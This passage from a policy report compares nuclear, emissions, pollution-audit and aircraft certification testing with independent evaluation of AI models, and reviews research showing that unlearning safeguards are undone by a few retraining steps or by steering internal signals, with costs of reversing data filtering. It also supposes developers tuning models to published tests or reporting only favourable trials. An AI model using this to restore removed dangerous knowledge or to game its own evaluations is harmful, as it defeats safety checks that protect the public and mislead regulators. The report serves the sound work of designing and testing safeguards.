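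In each test, the operators heated a bundle of 48 electric rods that stood in for the core, then started a simulated accident, usually by opening a valve to imitate a broken pipe. They kept chosen relief valves shut to simulate failures and recorded water levels, flows and temperatures. The heaters switched off automatically if the rods got too hot. The position of the failed valves affected the results. The four fourth-stage valves sit on two sides of the plant, and one side also has the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure.

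| Test | Accident | Fourth-stage valves that failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE design-basis test | Injection pipe broken in two | One of four, on the side without the pressuriser | Core stayed cool, though no water flowed in for a time |
| NRC test 5 | The same | Two of four, on the side without the pressuriser | Core uncovered, heaters switched off |
| NRC test 3 | The same | Two of four, on the pressuriser side | Core stayed covered, with a small rise in temperature |
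| NRC test 6 | Small break in a pipe that returns water to the vessel | Two of four, on the side without the pressuriser | Large tank never delivered water, heaters switched off |
| NRC test 11 | Loss of all AC power, no break | One of four, on the side without the pressuriser | Core stayed covered |
| NRC test 2 | Cooling lost while the plant was shut down | Three of four | Water level fell very low, then recovered |

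The DOE test and the NRC's test 5 differed by a single valve. In the DOE test, one valve was shut, and the core received no water for a period but kept cool by boiling off what it had until the large tank began to deliver. In test 5, two were shut, and the tank began to deliver only after the heaters had switched off. Welter and colleagues traced much of the difference to entrainment, in which steam carries droplets off the boiling surface. All the steam in test 5 had to leave through the break or the valves on the other side. Even when the water had sunk below the outlet pipe, liquid made up about 40 per cent, by weight, of what left through those valves. The design-basis tests alone would not have shown that one more shut valve could uncover the core, or that two failures on one side of the plant are worse than two on the other.

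These measurements were mainly useful for checking computer codes. Nobody can break a pipe in a full-sized plant as a test, so the NRC had to judge the AP1000 by calculation. To check a code, analysts give it the dimensions of the test rig, use it to calculate the accident, and compare the results with the measurements. If the two agree, the analysts have more reason to trust the code for the real plant. Welter and colleagues conclude that a code used for the AP1000 must either predict entrainment adequately or bound it, which means erring towards predicting too much entrainment.

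A small rig can stand in for a large plant because the physics of scaling is well understood. The time water takes to fall varies with the square root of the height, so in a rig a quarter as high, events happen in half the time. Engineers work out similar ratios for power, pipe widths and resistance to flow, and check that the rig preserves the ones that matter. Where it can't match the plant exactly, they try to make it overstate the danger rather than understate it. According to the scaling analysis for the AP1000, APEX overstated it for entrainment above the core once the water level had dropped far enough.

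Welter and colleagues report that the NRC's tests supported the accident analysis for certification. Westinghouse's own tests and calculations showed that the core would stay covered in every design-basis accident. Some combinations of failures did uncover the core in the NRC's tests, but Welter and colleagues describe them as highly unlikely. The tests therefore showed the limit of Westinghouse's claim without disproving it. This makes the AP1000 a good example of how to do confirmatory testing, but weak evidence that such testing catches false claims. Knowing that the NRC could run its own experiments may also have made Westinghouse more careful, though a single case can't show that.

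The NRC's eight tests took thirteen months and do not seem to have delayed the review. According to the NRC's *Issued Design Certification*, Westinghouse applied in March 2002 and the NRC staff approved the design in September 2004, two months after the last test. The NRC published its full report on the tests in August 2005. This was too late for outsiders to use it before the approval, but it was before the certification became final in January 2006.

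The tests were not fully independent of the earlier ones. Oregon State ran the rig for both DOE and the NRC, and its staff co-wrote the NRC's report. A mistake in the rig's scaling would have affected both sets of results, just as a flawed question set would affect the results of two AI testers who both used it. The ROSA tests had checked the AP600 on separate equipment.

The NRC also had to protect Westinghouse's trade secrets. It wrote a full version of the report for internal use and published one without the confidential details. In the public version, brackets mark each deletion and a letter code gives the reason. An AI evaluator could use the same method to protect a developer's secrets while showing readers where material was removed.

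### Reviews without new experiments

The NRC doesn't always run its own experiments, even when an applicant says its design can do without major safety equipment. Under the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), a small passive reactor needs no safety-grade electrical power, no emergency diesel generators, no pumps to inject water after an accident, and fewer staff in the control room. NuScale itself ran scaled tests of the whole system, in another facility at Oregon State. For its own check, the NRC relied mainly on audits and calculations with its own computer code.

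One serious problem came to light late in that review, without any experiment. In 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, pointed out that steam condensing inside the reactor would collect as water without boron, an element that helps to keep the nuclear reaction shut down. If that water then flowed into the core, the reaction might start again. NuScale changed the design. Careful reviewers can evidently find flaws that an applicant missed if they know the physics. They are less likely to find an effect that nobody has thought to put into the calculations, such as the loss of emergency water in Idaho.

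Britain's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), relies mostly on review. The company proposing a plant writes the safety case and pays for the tests behind it. ONR's inspectors judge the case against published principles and, when in doubt, hire contractors to repeat important calculations. ONR gave the AP1000 interim approval in 2011 with 51 issues still open, and accepted the design in 2017 after Westinghouse had resolved them. France is closer to the American model. Its technical institute, IRSN, advised the safety authority and also sponsored experiments, including tests of nuclear fuel in the Cabri research reactor, until the government merged the two bodies in 2025. But IRSN helped develop one of France's main accident codes, CATHARE, with the state atomic energy commission, the utility EDF and the reactor builder Framatome. Sharing a code saves work, but a mistake in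 it could appear in both the applicant's calculation and the official check.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Under the order, the NRC is to review only the risks that arise from new commercial use when DOE or the Department of War (formerly Defense) has already tested a reactor design and shown that it works safely. *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* (Camacho, 2025) describes an agreement to this effect that the NRC and DOE signed in October 2025, and reports warnings from some scientists and former regulators that the agreement could endanger public health.

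In April 2026, the NRC proposed adding this as a third route in 50.43(e). The NRC (2026) expected that it would not need to repeat the two departments' technical reviews where these overlapped with its own. Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups that campaign against nuclear power, objected that the plan conflicted with several laws, including the 1974 Act that created the NRC.

The NRC's final rule, released in October 2026, is more cautious and moves the new option into a separate paragraph, 50.43(f). An applicant may cite an earlier authorisation to show that it meets 50.43(e), but must explain how that authorisation satisfies the NRC's requirements and account for any changes in the design, site or hazards. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, the NRC received nearly 140 separate comments and added the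 new paragraph to make clear that its safety standards had not changed. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies, called the traditional routes slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that companies could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review". The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that staff guidance for such applications took effect on 23 November.

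DOE's role is awkward because it inherited the half of the old Atomic Energy Commission that developed reactors. If the NRC relies on DOE's tests, it restores some of the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974, although the NRC still makes the decision. DOE's sponsorship of the AP1000 tests shows that its data can be useful, but in that case the NRC then ran eight tests of its own.

The NRC may find it harder to run its own tests. FedScoop reports unusually high staff losses and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress the agency had lost its most experienced people. The NRC says that its research office will continue to serve the whole agency, but also that it wants a "right-sized" research programme that draws on work by DOE's laboratories. Outside scrutiny of NRC research may also weaken. The Vanguard USA's *NRC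 Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that would end the advisory committee's three-yearly reviews of the agency's safety research from February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections.

Time is also a constraint. Most applications for new reactors now follow an 18-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC finished its AP1000 tests about 28 months after Westinghouse applied, so a similar programme would have to start well before the application arrived or use an existing rig.

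Companies can also choose a new licensing framework, Part 53, which the NRC affirmed in March 2026. Its requirement to demonstrate safety features closely follows 50.43(e). Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that Part 53 gives a much larger role to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each accident is and how bad it would be. These estimates help determine which combinations of failures deserve attention, and therefore affect how far beyond the standard accidents there is reason to test.

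### How far the comparison holds for AI

The NRC's experiments added to the applicant's evidence, and many went outside the range the applicant had to cover. A government institute could test the filtered model in the same way. If the developer says the model resists a stated amount of retraining, the institute would retrain it for longer, with different data, and with biology papers in the prompt, to find out where the claim stops holding and how suddenly. A model that resists retraining alone and added papers alone might still fail when it gets both, much as the AP1000 rig coped with one failed valve but not with two on the same side.

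AI developers have weaker grounds for ignoring such combinations. Welter and colleagues could set aside the uncovered core because two valves rarely fail together by chance, but people who want to misuse a model will combine two attacks on purpose if that works. The chance that someone with enough skill and computing power will try is much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a valve.

A common objection is that reactors follow scaling laws and AI models do not. Engineers can apply APEX results to a full-sized plant because they know how heat and water behave at different sizes. AI researchers also use the term "scaling laws", but theirs mostly relate a model's average prediction error to its size, data and computing. They don't predict when a model will acquire or regain a particular skill. A successful test of filtering in a small model is therefore poor evidence about a much larger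 one.

An AI tester rarely needs a small copy. It can make an exact copy of the real model, try to break it and throw it away, which no nuclear regulator can do with a power plant. This usually removes the need to extrapolate from a small model to a large one, but the tester still has to extrapolate if attackers can afford more retraining than it can. It could measure how much knowledge returns after 10, 100 and 1,000 units of retraining, which would give some indication of how much returns after 10,000, but no theory guarantees that the curve continues smoothly. A well-funded institute can probably match most attackers' budgets for a 7-billion-parameter model, and then it needs little extrapolation. It might not be able to match them for the largest models.

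The other objection is that reactor designs stay the same for years, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. An American design certification lasts 15 years, so 13 months of testing is reasonable. Many AI models would be out of date before such a programme ended.

But reactor designs change more than this suggests. Westinghouse applied to amend the AP1000 certification in 2007, kept submitting revisions until 2011, and had to get the NRC's approval for the changes. Oregon State tested the AP1000 by modifying the rig it had used for the AP600. Testers of AI models could likewise keep a set of retraining methods and confidential questions and adapt them to each new model. The published file of an open-weight model also never changes, whatever users do to their own copies. A regulator could accept only that this exact file lacks the capability, and ask for new tests when the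 developer changes the filter or trains a larger model.

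## Field evidence from other industries on who pays and who checks

The NRC's tests of the AP1000 are little help in judging how well outside checks catch false claims, because they did not expose one. Pollution audits, car emissions tests and aircraft certification are better evidence. In all three, companies gained from a good result, and investigators later worked out how the results had misled the regulator.

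### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory chooses the auditor and pays it. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and ruled that an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate.

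Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and picked about half at random for reformed audits. The other plants kept the old system. The researchers made four changes for the reformed group:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
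2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been close to the engineers' readings.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements in both groups.

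| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees ($480), from the plant | 45,000 rupees ($900), from a central fund |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 84 per cent | About 67 per cent |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | About 56 per cent | About 61 per cent |
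| Violations that auditors reported (rough estimate) | About 35 per cent | About 86 per cent |

The estimate in the last row follows from the two rows above it, if auditors rarely reported violations that did not exist. A clean report would raise a regulator's confidence from 0.70, the starting probability in the earlier calculation, to only 0.78 if the tester were as unreliable as the old auditors, and to 0.94 if it were as reliable as the reformed ones.

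Under the old system, many auditors seem to have made up their numbers. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of their readings fell just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), compared with only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. The average audit fee was also well below Duflo and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a full set of measurements. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new system than at the others, so the reform changed how the same firms behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

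Plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up their waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small violations.

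Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the researchers had not randomised its timing, so something else might have caused the jump. The changes also depend on one another. Repeat measurements give an auditor little reason to be honest if factories can still choose the most lenient firm, and a central fund does not stop factories from shopping around unless somebody else assigns the auditors. The experiment therefore gives weak support to an AI scheme that pays evaluators from a common fund but lets developers choose them.

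The accuracy bonus would be hard to copy because it requires a trustworthy second measurement, and nobody has one for whether a model has a particular capability. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes the thing being inspected to see whether the inspector notices. An AI regulator could occasionally send evaluators an unfiltered model disguised as a filtered one, and fail any evaluator that reported no dangerous knowledge in it.

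### Confirmatory tests of car emissions

American car manufacturers test their own vehicles, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of the tests. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes the procedure. Before selling a group of similar models, the manufacturer submits results from five standard driving tests and discloses any device that changes how the emission controls work. The EPA then picks some vehicles, partly at random and partly because they look risky, and tests them in its own laboratory in Michigan, where each car runs on rollers while equipment collects its exhaust. Published regulations set the car's speed for every second of the test. The main city-driving test lasts about 31 minutes.

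Volkswagen wrote software that recognised official emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but switched off important parts of them in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. Volkswagen neither employed nor chose the EPA's testers. But its cars were clean under the conditions of the official test, so when the EPA repeated that test it could only confirm the company's results.

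The EPA learned of the problem from outsiders. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of a few diesel cars on the road and published the results in 2014. In September 2015 the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of cheating. By January 2017 the company faced $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties.

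The EPA told its inspectors that it had missed the fraud because diesel cars were a very small part of the American market, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and the agency had relied entirely on the standard tests. Outside experts agreed that there had been no obvious warning sign, and said that people had expected heavy penalties to deter cheating. But the EPA had known about such devices for decades, and in 1974 it had accused Volkswagen itself of failing to disclose two of them. Roadside sensors in Colorado had also recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagen's cars before the university's study, though nobody noticed until later.

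After the scandal the EPA began to vary its tests by altering the standard driving patterns, adding new ones and measuring exhaust on the road with portable equipment. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in about three model years of diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended telling manufacturers in general terms what to expect from the new tests, but not the exact methods.

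The same approach would suit the filtered 7-billion-parameter model. If a regulator published its biology questions and retraining settings, a developer could adjust its word list until the model passed, and a government institute that repeated the published test would miss any capability the test did not cover. This kind of tuning can happen without fraud. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the gap between emissions on the road and in the laboratory has widened over time as manufacturers optimised their cars for the standard tests.

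The Volkswagen case does not show how often confirmatory testing works. The EPA has caught other companies by checking the figures that go into a test. Before testing a car on rollers, the laboratory needs to know how much force the car would have to overcome on a real road. A manufacturer that understates this force makes its cars look cleaner and more economical. EPA audits of manufacturers' force figures led to a $100 million penalty. The equivalent for the filtered model would be to check the developer's records of what it removed, and whether the unfiltered comparison model was otherwise trained in the same way.

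### Aircraft certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a company such as Boeing selects some of its own employees to decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether parts of a design meet the agency's rules. This lets the FAA use engineers who know the aircraft. The best argument for letting AI developers test their own models is likewise that they know the models.

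The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The failure of a single sensor could trigger it.

In preliminary findings, the House Transportation Committee (2020) described "inherent conflicts of interest" among Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed faulty engineering assumptions, secrecy at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee documented several cases in which these employees knew about safety issues and did not tell the FAA. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of the employees raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 but not with the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough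 to address those concerns.

Boeing also influenced what the FAA looked at. Good Morning America quotes the committee's finding that the company failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety and played down that it was new, to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken about ten seconds to react to the software, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react within four, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not report the test and had no legal duty to do so. An AI developer could likewise retrain its filtered model, find that the dangerous knowledge returned in some trials, and submit only the trials in which it did not.

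The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. The FAA did not accept that delegation had failed in general, and replied that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", as AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports. The reply has some force, because two crashes of one model cannot show whether the FAA's own engineers would have done better across all the aircraft it certifies. The committee criticised both the FAA's and Boeing's work on the MAX. Both organisations maintained that the aircraft had met the rules, which led the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, to call it "compliant and not safe", as quoted by Good Morning America.

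Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), but kept delegation. If a system can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, the manufacturer must now tell the FAA how it works and how it can fail. Manufacturers must also report new information that would materially change their earlier submissions. A company that knowingly breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate the main safety findings on features whose failure could be catastrophic until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.

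Since January 2022, the FAA has also had to approve each new employee a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and it can withdraw approval at any time. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) adds that the Act makes it illegal to interfere with these employees' work or put undue pressure on them. The Act also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to delegate as much as it could. But the manufacturer still selects these employees, and most still depend on it for their salaries.

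### What carries over to AI

Regulators in all three industries had problems when they relied on results that companies could influence. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their auditors. Boeing employed the people who acted for the FAA, and Volkswagen knew the test in advance. Changing who pays would not have solved the problem with Volkswagen, because the EPA's laboratory was already independent of the company.

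Engineers in Gujarat could detect auditors' false reports by measuring the same pollutants in the same way. Repeating the laboratory test would not have caught Volkswagen, because its results were true but did not apply outside the laboratory. With the filtered model, a regulator has reason to doubt both the developer's reporting and its tests, so it should repeat some of those tests and vary others.

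The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence of the three because it had a control group, whereas the Volkswagen and 737 MAX cases became famous because the checks had failed. But the experiment took place in the market least like AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, so the researchers could easily assign them at random. Few laboratories can test whether retraining restores a model's knowledge of virology. Random assignment among two or three of them would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient, but each laboratory would know that it would probably test the same developer again.

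AI evaluations are also harder to compare than chimney emissions tests. Engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, which can be checked against a legal limit. Two AI evaluators may disagree because one is better at drawing out a model's capabilities, and a regulator that rewarded agreement might discourage the better evaluator from reporting what the other missed.

Late discoveries can also do more harm with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it. Volkswagen's cars were already on the road when the university measured them, but regulators could still order repairs, and aviation regulators could still ground the 737 MAX after the second crash. The filtered model would need varied, unannounced tests, like those the EPA adopted after the Volkswagen scandal, before its release.

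## Laboratory tests of removed capabilities, and who ran them

AI researchers test removed capabilities mostly by retraining a published model and measuring how much of the capability returns. Early experiments tested unlearning, which developers apply to a finished model. Later ones tested models trained on little or no text about the dangerous subject. The people who built a safeguard were usually the first to test it. Outsiders then tried harder to undo unlearning and found it much weaker than it had first appeared.

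### Unlearning claims and what survived of them

Most of this research uses a test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, 1,273 of them on biology, about expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Li and colleagues also introduced a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which lowered scores almost to that level.

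According to Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, the inventors of RMU tested it against several attacks. They reported that it withstood an automated search for prompts and attempts to read the knowledge from the model's internal signals, but that retraining on the removed texts easily undid it, which was its main weakness. They had designed RMU for models behind an interface, whose users cannot change the parameters.

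Łucki and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and Princeton University, downloaded the published RMU model, which has 7 billion parameters. Unlearning had reduced the share of biology questions the model answered correctly from 64.4 per cent to 29.9 per cent. Retraining on five examples of the removed material raised the score to 62.4 per cent, and retraining instead on ten examples from a collection that excluded this material raised it to 61.6 per cent. When the researchers altered the model's internal signals without any retraining, it scored 64.7 per cent. RMU had evidently hidden the knowledge without removing it.

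For comparison, Łucki and colleagues trained the same model to refuse questions on the subject. Its score fell to 27.9 per cent and rose to 57.3 per cent after similar retraining, so RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training. Their results supported part of the original claim, since they recovered little from the RMU model's intermediate layers (31.8 per cent, against 48.2 per cent for the refusing model). But the model did not resist automated prompts as claimed, because a search adapted to RMU raised its score to 53.9 per cent.

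A defender of unlearning can object that retraining may teach a model the subject afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They begin with a definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the model's parameters after training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact completely if and only if

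I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another. In other words, someone who studied the unlearned parameters could do no better than toss a coin.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century, and divided them into five groups of 157. After applying an unlearning method to all five groups, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. If the facts in the fifth group were really gone, this retraining should not have brought them back. They then calculated a recovery rate:

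accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Because both models get the same retraining, any general improvement in answering multiple-choice questions affects both the top and bottom of the recovery rate fraction. Deeb and Roger mainly used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and three unlearning methods, including RMU. Where the model kept its other abilities, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method.

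They also found that unlearning looked more durable when the model had learned the facts in a short extra round of training than when it had learned them in its original training. A developer who tests a method on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it works. A high score on the fifth group shows that the information was still there, but a low score could mean either that it was gone or that the retraining failed to bring it out.

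Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 and attacked the resulting models in eleven ways. The retraining attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the model's parameters after it processes a batch of text. Every method that left the model otherwise useful lost more than 30 percentage points of its effect on the biology questions. For six of the eight methods, a single retraining step restored more than 25 points.

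Two of the co-authors, Rohit Gandikota and Domenic Rosati, had developed methods tested in this comparison. The best attack raised the biology score from 24 to 71 per cent for Gandikota's method and from 29 to 65 per cent for Rosati's. So inventors can publish unfavourable results about their own safeguards, although these two did so with colleagues who had no stake in either method.

Only one method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), resisted retraining well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for this purpose. While training the safeguard, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker's retraining and adjusted the model so that the attack would fail. They reported that TAR resisted hundreds of steps of retraining, and they tested it against up to 26 attacks, including some they added after those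 attacks broke earlier versions. In the tests by Che and colleagues, only one of nine retraining attacks raised a TAR model's score by more than ten points. But the TAR models wrote so badly that this resistance was of little use. On a conversation test they scored 0.12 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Che and colleagues trained most of these models themselves, and TAR's inventors might have produced a better one.

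Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied several such safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and warned against relying on them too heavily. They found that TAR's resistance varied when retraining continued for 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this but maintained their claim for 500 steps. Their original statement that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after hundreds of steps" still holds, but a regulator would need to know its upper limit.

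These outside tests probably make unlearning look somewhat worse than a random sample of tests would, since breaking a safeguard is a more publishable result than confirming it. The outside groups also overlapped, as Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang and Peter Henderson worked on both the Łucki and the Qi papers. Even so, different teams using different methods agreed that retraining quickly brings the knowledge back, and Li and colleagues had already said so. The dispute was mostly about which attackers mattered. A regulator who looked only at RMU's benchmark score, and not at whom RMU was meant to stop, could have concluded that an open-weight model lacked a capability that retraining on ten short examples would restore.

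Developers have sometimes skipped this test. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reports on its safety tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight models, do not mention any attacks that altered the models themselves.

### Data filtering in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues divided the work on their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models between two organisations. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and training, and Stephen Casper of AISI led the attacks. This partly separated the builder from the attacker, but O'Brien and Casper led the same paper and wrote much of it together.

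The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which was enough for the unfiltered one to reach 50 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. They then found that a test-taker who knows no biology can get 46 per cent right by always picking the longest answer. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a second set of 1,076 questions on which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second set.

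For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on two passes through 24,453 biology papers from the WMDP collection, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. This was more retraining than in any earlier experiment they compared theirs with. The filtered models resisted the attack far better than unfiltered models with an unlearning safeguard. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid the unlearning in the unfiltered ones.

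The filter did not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with another AI model's help, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together. A developer who tested each attack separately could have missed this failure.

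O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on deliberately false biology documents, but found no convincing benefit. They then retrained another group's models, whose original training data had been filtered for toxic text, and these did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering may support a claim that a model lacks knowledge of virology, but not that it won't write abuse.

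The experiments leave large gaps. O'Brien and colleagues tested models of only one size, which had not been trained as chatbots, and used only multiple-choice questions. They also say that a different attack would probably bring out more of the removed capability than theirs did.

### The price of undoing a filter

Ten thousand steps is far more than the 16 that undid most unlearning, but running them costs so little that the result looks weak. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which Aaron Maiwald and eleven co-authors published in October 2026, concludes that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had needed about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips for four retraining runs. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run takes close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour.

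They calculated this from the published running times and did not repeat the attack. They took the original result to mean that 10,000 steps were enough to restore the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues say that their models resisted up to that point. So $50 is the price of the attack that the models resisted, and a full recovery might cost more. Even ten times as much retraining would cost only about $500.

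O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run several thousand. They expect the main obstacle to be the data. Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, and O'Brien and colleagues think that suitable retraining texts might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help. The material a developer filters out is often public, so an attacker might save part of this by collecting it again, but would have to know which documents matter and which are wrong. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they removed.

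In the protein experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2-type models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each size with and without viral proteins, and the strictest filter also removed similar proteins from other organisms. They then retrained filtered models on the viral proteins, which are easy to get, and counted a model as recovered when it performed as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

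Filtering made the models worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. At 3 billion parameters, it also made them worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, lowering the average rank correlation with laboratory measurements by 0.124. Retraining restored the lost abilities almost entirely. The most expensive retraining, which restored the ability to fill in missing parts of sequences at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. These figures are ranges because the researchers measured performance only at intervals.

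The unfiltered models of equal size were essential here. Maiwald and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a team including Maiwald and his co-author Oliver Crook retrained the filtered genome model Evo 2. This improved some dual-use abilities, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could tell how much of the lost ability it had restored.

In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. They measured how well the models predicted proteins, which they do not equate with an ability to cause harm. They leave out the cost of finding the sequences, which is reasonable because most are public. The retrained models also got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses.

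A claim of inability stated only in training steps is hard to interpret because batch sizes differ. A step in the protein experiment covered about 262,000 tokens, roughly eight times as many as a step in the attack on the filtered language models. Dollar figures are easier to compare, but they can understate the difficulty if they leave out the data and skill an attacker needs. A regulator should ask for the full cost of recovering the capability, with computing and data priced separately.

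### Bigger models and stronger methods

These safeguards might become stronger or weaker as models grow, and most of the evidence so far comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, because unfiltered models improved faster with size than filtered ones. They report that Neil Rathi and Alec Radford saw the same trend in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and that Roland and colleagues saw it in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

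The cost of recovery also rose with size in the protein models. By the study's own conversion, restoring the ability to fill in sequences took about $1 to $1.50 of computing at 150 million parameters and up to $79 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but part of the increase comes from each token costing more to process in a bigger model. It is less clear whether bigger models also need more data to recover. In the protein study they did, both in absolute terms and as a share of the original training data. The increase in share contradicts what Rathi and Radford had found.

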